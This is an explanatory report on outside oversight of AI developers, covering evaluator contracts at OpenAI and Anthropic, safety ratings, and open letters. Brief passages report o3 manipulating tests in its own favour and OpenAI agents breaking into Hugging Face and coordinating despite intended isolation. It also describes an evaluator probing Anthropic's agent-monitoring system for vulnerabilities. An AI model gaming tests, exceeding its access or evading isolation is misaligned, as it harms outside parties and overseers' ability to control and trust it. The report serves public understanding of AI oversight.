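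Employees can tell an evaluator which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A company that chooses whom the evaluator can interview can leave out worried engineers, and those who are interviewed may keep quiet if a manager sits in.

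Evaluators can easily concede testing time because the shortage only becomes obvious later. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025 than with earlier ones. METR still reported that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, but expected that more work would have drawn better performance from the model. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is, and the company can still announce that outsiders tested it.

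OpenAI offers all its outside assessors money or free model use and says that no payment depends on the result. But an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to upset the client. METR accepts no compensation for its assessments.

Redaction is harder, because developers have genuine secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past negotiations, who said that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can also be what a developer regards as crucial intellectual property. If an agreement lets the company cut anything it calls confidential, the company can remove the evidence for an unwelcome finding and leave only the evaluator's unsupported claim. An agreement that limits redactions to a short, closed list of categories is safer.

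If the company can also block publication, the public will mostly see favourable reports. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. The contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and they made the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor would therefore need OpenAI's permission to tell readers what the company had refused to show it.

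Giving up the right to disclose limits on access is probably the worst concession an evaluator can make. Readers need to know that an evaluator had only six days and incomplete records to judge how much weight to give its report. The right should also be fairly easy to win, because an evaluator can describe what it did not see without revealing trade secrets. An evaluator with little bargaining power could reasonably ask for this right first and refuse to work without it.

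### From the Hugging Face breach to Anthropic's terms

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI needed an outside account of what had happened. It gave access to two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They had noticed gaps in the data, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit.

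Their report, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had worked together although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how a test would score them.

The three evaluators had far more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they admitted delegating much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

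OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. They also disclosed that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator can therefore soften its report without being threatened. Readers can take this influence into account only because METR and Redwood disclosed it, which few evaluators would have done.

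On 12 September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how Anthropic trains them. Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Sam Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day.

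OpenAI then published its own principles, described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). They included giving a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That is sensible when a report reveals a weakness that attackers could use, but without a deadline it could delay publication indefinitely.

The evaluators also organised, publishing a letter that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. In late September the leading developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. The one-page accord does not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

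After the promises, the parties still had to agree on contracts. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to competitors. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Such a bar would be awkward because so few organisations are qualified to do the work.

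Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that its previous evaluators controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it only redacted confidential information. However, a contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which comes close to a veto if a contract defines such information broadly enough.

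METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it wanted evaluators' access to code and infrastructure to be comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, adds that Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The six could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (the design of the model). Anthropic cannot veto what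 METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly as long as it does not reveal what the company removed.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out a narrow investigation and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. Reuters reports that SecureBio is working at the lowest level on the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

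Anthropic seems to have softened its position by 8 October, several days before Reuters published its story. The story therefore cannot explain the change, although the company may have known that reporters were asking questions. Anthropic had also made a public commitment in September and was about to sell shares, and OpenAI's breach had made the whole industry's assurances less convincing. All these pressures favoured a softer position, and no public evidence shows how much each one mattered.

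### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI the same week. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

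The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's. Most details about Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those about Apollo from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The table also draws on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes several of OpenAI's terms. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

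| Agreement | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people assess risks, incidents and practices | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessment teams | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews one chapter of a risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people spend four months on whether models covertly work against their developers | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
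| Transluce at OpenAI | Checks OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and many transcripts | Editorial control, with redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Plans two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | For the alignment assessment, checkpoints and records from one large training run | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
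| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish what it learns as the work progresses |

Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. METR's assessment is narrower than the one it had proposed in October, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Von Arx points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees.

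Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI chooses them. If other employees approach Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which is likely to deter those with something awkward to report. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

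Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, and one of the three safety researchers it fired in October. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". The published terms support his reading, though as a dismissed employee he may have a grievance. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, and notes that the company presented the programme as a way of meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. He still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners and nobody had forced it to.

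OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added in a statement to NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce says it and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

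The new terms are still better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts. Transluce controls the text of its report and can publish the conditions of its work, including every request for more access and whether OpenAI granted it. Its full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes that Transluce cannot settle with executives. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious remaining problem, because a developer's most capable models are often ones it has not released.

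Anthropic's example was apparently not enough to get the same terms from OpenAI. OpenAI negotiated with four organisations that wanted different things and perhaps would have accepted different terms. If one of them had refused to begin without unrestricted interviews, OpenAI could have gone ahead with the other three. The September letter was a step towards what Long calls collective power. It would have had more force if the leading evaluators had also agreed not to sign contracts that didn't meet its conditions.

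### Objections and replies

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task. If all six are technical staff, six people would be about a quarter of the technical staff METR lists.

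Anthropic also chose METR, and a company is likely to choose an evaluator it finds tolerable. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust now has to approve the choice of external reviewers, which helps somewhat, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance. METR's best defence is that it published criticism of Anthropic's risk report in May, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later. That is hard to explain if Anthropic only wanted flattery. However, the criticism concerned the quality of one argument and did not threaten a product launch. Nobody has yet seen how METR or Anthropic would behave if METR found a reason to stop a launch.

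Access that depends on goodwill can also end at any time. Amodei compared his plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can end any authority METR has over it. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, explicitly or implicitly, that they give something up for their privileged access.

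Defenders can reply that a company would be embarrassed to expel an evaluator it had invited in so publicly, and that doing so might alarm investors. This gives the evaluator some protection against sudden expulsion, but less against a gradual loss of access, because the company can answer more slowly, approve fewer interviews or narrow the next project without cancelling anything. OpenAI delivered less than Altman had promised, and the critics could do little except complain. A record of requests and refusals like Transluce's would at least make a gradual loss of access visible.

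Another objection is that evaluators make a company look responsible without changing what it does. The testers of OpenAI's Astra model said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Mother Jones objects to the word "collaborations" for the new programme, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the assessors examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the published terms support its criticism.

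Evaluators can answer that even if the company ignores their findings, legislators, journalists, customers and courts can use them. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight. The danger is greatest when a company advertises an evaluator's presence and readers never learn how little the evaluator saw, so the right to disclose limits on access matters here too.

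### Findings that changed something

The clearest documented change to a safeguard was at Anthropic. METR (2026) reports that one of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring and securing the AI agents it uses internally. Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions. He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which had been fixed by the time METR published its account in March. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report, so the improvement was modest.

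Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained a version to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. Outside assessors reviewed this work over several weeks and recommended improvements. OpenAI says it changed the final procedure in response. It published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

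The assessors did not stop or delay a release in either case. OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but its examples concern methods and evidence, and none involves a model it held back. Companies could have held models back privately because of an assessment, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent the evaluator from saying so. Still, the public evidence shows evaluators improving tests and safeguards, but it does not show them deciding whether a model is released.

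When negotiating access, an evaluator could try to narrow that gap by asking the company to write down, before testing begins, which results would make it postpone a release or add a safeguard. The evaluator could also ask for a published response to each recommendation, as OpenAI gave for gpt-oss. The company could still ignore the findings, but it would have to explain why.

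## Rating companies and exposing broken promises

An organisation without inside access to AI developers can still read what they publish. Developers have made many safety promises, in their own policies and at summits, and someone has to check whether they kept them. A rating summarises the answer as a grade that journalists can print. Exposing a broken promise means comparing one company's conduct with what it said earlier. Neither method requires a contract with the company, so the company has no right to redact the result.

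### From a promise to a score

A rater collects companies' promises, turns each into a question with a checkable answer, and scores every company, quoting the evidence for each score. Each company should then have a chance to correct mistakes before publication. Repeating the same questions later lets readers see what has changed.

Turning promises into questions is the hardest part of rating companies, because their promises tend to be broad, such as giving priority to research on AI's risks to society. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight such commitments, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. It splits the one about societal risks into four yes-or-no questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. All 30 questions take their wording from the commitments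 themselves, so that no company could complain of being held to a stricter promise. A company scored a yes only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024.

OpenAI came top with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But a zero means only that the researchers found no public proof of protection. Just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it.

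Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. A recent government deadline comes close to meeting this standard. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A rater could check in January which developers have named an auditor, although judging the auditors would take longer.

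Researchers at SaferAI scored companies' whole frontier safety policies instead of single promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives 12 companies a score between 0% and 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It includes the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, along with suggestions for improvement.

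One criterion is whether the company has described how much risk it will accept. Meta got 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. xAI got 50%, because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10%, because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. Readers can check these scores against the passages they are based on.

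Anthropic scored highest overall with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%. That figure is probably more useful to campaigners than the ranking, because it is hard for a manager to call a practice impossible when a competitor has already committed to it.

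The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than safety policies. For the fourth edition, published in July, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across domains.

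| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | F | 0.33 |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety policy and running more tests. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

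Small changes between rounds deserve little weight because the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one reviewer was new. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but its score was only 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### How weights change the order

Scores also depend on how much weight each dimension gets. Stelling and colleagues weighted their four dimensions equally, so Anthropic's overall score is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%, and OpenAI's is (32 + 28 + 38 + 35) ÷ 4, or about 33%. The last column of the table shows the average without governance.

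| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Published total | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |

Anthropic leads only because of its governance score, which counts for 25% of the total. If governance counted for less than about 19%, OpenAI would come first. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would fall from third to fifth if governance did not count at all.

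SaferAI had also helped write G42's policy, as the study discloses. That doesn't make the scores dishonest, but a company that writes its policy with a rater's help will probably include what that rater looks for. A rater in this position could ask someone else to score the company.

The choice of evidence matters as much as the weights. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, but AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A rater should therefore publish the scores for each dimension and check whether the ranking stays the same under a few reasonable sets of weights. If it doesn't, sorting companies into broad groups would be more honest than ranking them.

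### Do ratings change conduct?

The best evidence that ratings change companies' behaviour comes from pollution. KLD, a firm that served socially responsible investors, expanded its environmental ratings to many companies that had not asked for them. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, 2010) tracked the toxic emissions of several hundred firms and found that those with poor initial ratings later improved more than the others. Most of the difference came from firms in highly regulated industries and firms that could improve cheaply.

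The ratings may not explain all of the improvement, since poor performers may have had more room to improve anyway. But American law required the firms to report their emissions, so the researchers could measure conduct separately from the rating. That has not been possible in AI so far. A rater of AI companies usually has to judge improvement from the same kind of company documents used for the original score.

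If AI companies respond to ratings as polluters do, ratings should get them to make easy changes that regulators are about to require, and the evidence so far fits that prediction. In the July 2025 edition of its ratings, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. A year later, the institute's researchers found that Anthropic had done so too. The rating may have prompted Anthropic, since publishing an existing policy takes little effort. But in the meantime California had passed SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, and the law may have been the reason instead. It is similarly unclear whether ratings led Meta to publish a more detailed safety policy, because the policy appeared as American and European deadlines approached.

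Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). He pointed out that more than half the companies had answered it, whereas at first there had been little interest. Five of nine answered, which suggests that they care about their grades, but it does not show that they made their models safer. Tegmark also has an interest in the index's success.

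Companies can publish more while committing to less. xAI released a draft safety policy in February 2025 and a final version that August. Stelling and colleagues found that the final version had dropped the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. It had released the model without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, although its policy promised to share such results. xAI published the model card in August, after safety researchers at rival companies complained publicly.

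Ratings have not prevented companies from weakening the promises that are most expensive to keep either. The institute published its first index in November 2024, and by the fourth edition its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. The Stanford HAI *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds that frontier developers are disclosing less, and that independent tests do not always confirm what developers report. The companies might have retreated further without ratings, but this cannot be tested because there is no comparison group of unrated frontier developers.

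The Future of Life Institute says it wants to counter commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure". On this evidence, such pressure probably helps persuade companies to publish a policy, but there is little sign that it can make them delay a profitable model, so an organisation that wants a delay needs someone with the power to order one.

### Exposing one company's conduct

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring had two officials to persuade, the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which controlled the company it later set up to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. American charities must use their assets for their stated purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to enforce this.

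In April 2025 law professors, Nobel laureates and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both attorneys general to stop the plan. They relied heavily on OpenAI's own statements about why a non-profit had to be in charge. A coalition of Californian non-profits separately petitioned their state's attorney general. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control, and said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

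The critics kept going because the details were still undecided. In June two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of documents, press reports and former insiders' statements about the company's governance, leadership and culture. Most of the material was already public but scattered. Having it in one place made it easy to contrast, for example, OpenAI's original promise to cap investors' returns at 100 times their money with its plan to remove the cap. OpenAI later subpoenaed the Midas Project and other critics.

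In October 2025 the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead on several conditions:

- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to halt a model's release.
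- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The critics lost on other points. OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns, the foundation ended up with about a quarter of the company's shares, and almost the same people sat on both boards, which makes it less likely that one will overrule the other. But the conditions have already helped an outside assessor, Transluce, which can take disputes with OpenAI's executives to the Safety and Security Committee.

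It is uncertain how much of this the critics achieved, because Delaware's attorney general was already reviewing the plan before the April letter and Elon Musk was suing to block it. Still, OpenAI reversed its central proposal within two weeks of the letter and publicly credited people outside the company, which is stronger evidence of influence than any rating can offer. The critics also had a decision with a set date, a legal duty and officials who could reject the plan, advantages that other campaigns can't count on.

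The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had none of these when it published a statement called "MisAnthropic" on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Mint, the signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of using its reputation for caution to win over investors, employees and the public while it retreated from earlier commitments and pursued AI that improves itself. Their evidence included Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. The centre also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

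The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Unusually, they included both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, also signed, which made it easier to dismiss the statement as rivalry.

Anthropic had already answered the main charge in February, when it cited competition as its reason for dropping the promise. Its endorsement of SB 53 does not settle the centre's allegation about legislation, because a company can endorse a law after trying to weaken it. Drafts and lobbying records would be better evidence than either side's description.

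The listing gave the statement an audience of new investors, but Anthropic did not need anyone's approval of its safety record to start trading the next morning. The statement probably did not cause the training delay that Anthropic announced later that month, since the company had already disclosed a delay in October.

Some of the charges are also easier for an outsider to check than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy and see that a promise has been removed, but "not a safe AI company" is a judgement that depends on how safe a company has to be. An organisation that publishes both kinds of claim should present them separately, so that a dispute about the judgement doesn't discredit the facts.

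### How ratings go wrong

The most common weakness of ratings is that they measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they may overrate a company that writes detailed commitments and ignores them, or underrate one that is careful but says little. They also cannot tell whether a threshold is set too high to identify a dangerous model. On 16 of their 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Such companies may have good ideas, but a company with a less capable model can also promise more because it is less likely to have to act on it.

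Scoring companies on their documents can also reward length. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for describing how it protects its models, with nearly three pages that named particular encryption standards. Such detail is some evidence of real security, but a company that learns how the scoring works can add pages, which costs less than improving security. SaferAI now scores only the safety policies, partly because counting everything a company publishes would favour large companies. Yes-or-no questions like those about the White House commitments also reduce the problem, since a company gains nothing from answering at length.

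Errors are rarer but can be damaging. The summary table of the latest index lists OpenAI's grade as a C, but the results section once lists it as a C+. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an agency story about the index, swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and Z.ai. Neither error affects the findings, but a company that dislikes its grade can use one to cast doubt on the rest. The Future of Life Institute provides an address for corrections. It would be safer to send each company its draft entry a couple of weeks before publication and to keep a public list of every later change.

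Companies also question the institute's impartiality. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its worries about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which promotes AI bills. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These are only two of the 37 indicators and could be dropped with little loss, but they allow a company to say that its grade partly measures agreement with the institute.

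Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But Mistral had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish a safety policy, which it could have done without changing how it releases its models. Two years later, the institute's researchers found no such policy.

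The worst failure would be to teach companies that openness is dangerous. Anthropic came first in both the index and SaferAI's study, yet it was the target of "MisAnthropic". When it dropped its promise to pause, it published long explanations that critics could quote. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their policies without clear justification, so critics had much less to quote.

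A lack of information can also help a company's grade. Some of the index's reviewers thought there was little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, but others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost credit because of such reports. A rater can reduce this unfairness by scoring missing evidence as zero and penalising unexplained changes more than explained ones.

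Another remedy is to test the models as well as read the documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a project that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The project found large differences, and downloadable models did worst. A company cannot improve its score on such tests by writing a longer policy, but the tests cannot cover its unreleased models without its cooperation.

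## Putting risks on the public agenda

Legislators who have never thought about frontier models have little reason to care that one developer got a D for safety. Ratings and draft rules can interest them only after someone has made the risk an issue that voters and journalists expect officials to address. Safety organisations try to do this mainly through open letters, the press and people who leave AI companies.

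### From a private worry to a public issue

Engineers may worry among themselves for years that AI systems will soon design their successors faster than anyone can check them, without any official having to respond. To get a response, advocates need a claim short enough for a newsreader to repeat. They also need messengers the audience has reason to believe, either because those messengers know the technology or because they give something up by speaking out.

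Putting a risk on the agenda also takes an event that makes waiting look dangerous. Advocates can't honestly create that event, so they prepare everything else and try to be ready when a policy window opens. They also need a request that a particular person has the power to grant. An official who hears only that AI is frightening can express concern and do nothing, but has to accept, refuse or visibly avoid a specific request.

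Four well-known statements combined these elements differently.

| Statement | Wording | Signatories | Request | Clearest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several paragraphs on risks to society | Researchers, technology executives, then the general public | Developers stop training the largest models for six months | A reply from European legislators, but no pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | One sentence of 22 words | Scientists and heads of AI companies | None | Political leaders repeated its language |
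| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | One sentence of 30 words | Scientists, celebrities, politicians of left and right | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Wide press coverage, but no ban |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Two short paragraphs and a request | Employees of frontier developers | The American government supports work on tools for slowing AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

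The pause letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, was among the signatories. Developers carried on training, but within three weeks twelve members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded. They agreed with the letter's core message, though not with its more alarming claims, and called for a world summit on powerful AI.

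The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk contained no request, which made it easy for the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to sign. The day after it appeared, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, assured the public that his government was looking at the matter carefully, and a week later he announced the AI safety summit. That September, the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in her annual address. The statement clearly influenced what leaders said, but the evidence that it influenced what they did is weaker, because Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies before it appeared.

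In 2025 the Future of Life Institute restored the request and sought new supporters. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* describes how the institute recruited the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck to appeal to President Trump's supporters. The list of supporters also included a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. This range of people makes the cause hard to dismiss as partisan, but few of them could say what was happening inside an AI developer.

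### Working through the companies' own staff

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

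The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Zvi reprints a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, that 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

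Zvi credits the wording for much of this support. The organisers asked for preparations, not an immediate slowdown. They wrote of "pacing" AI, a milder word than "pausing", and did not spell out the worst dangers. This allowed people who disagreed about nearly everything else to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the developer Safe Superintelligence, warned in a comment reproduced by Financial Express that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

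Headlines can lose the careful wording of a statement. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, who had talked to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

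The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter. Two former OpenAI employees, Page Hedley and Steven Adler, lead Guidelight. Encode calls itself "a small advocacy team" on its website, and in *Our values and priorities* it lists employees of AI companies among the people it consults every day. Neither group could have drawn much attention by warning that AI research might soon run out of control, because both had said similar things before. The same claim was newsworthy when it came from people who build the models, and a manager could hardly reply that they did not understand the technology.

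Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI had already signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. They were asking their own managers to refuse a customer. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the government instead, so people could sign without accusing their employer of anything.

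OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government. Anthropic supported the petition outright. Endorsing the petition was easy for both companies because it required nothing of them. Anthropic had also argued in June that the world lacked tools for deliberately pacing AI, so the organisers did not have to persuade it.

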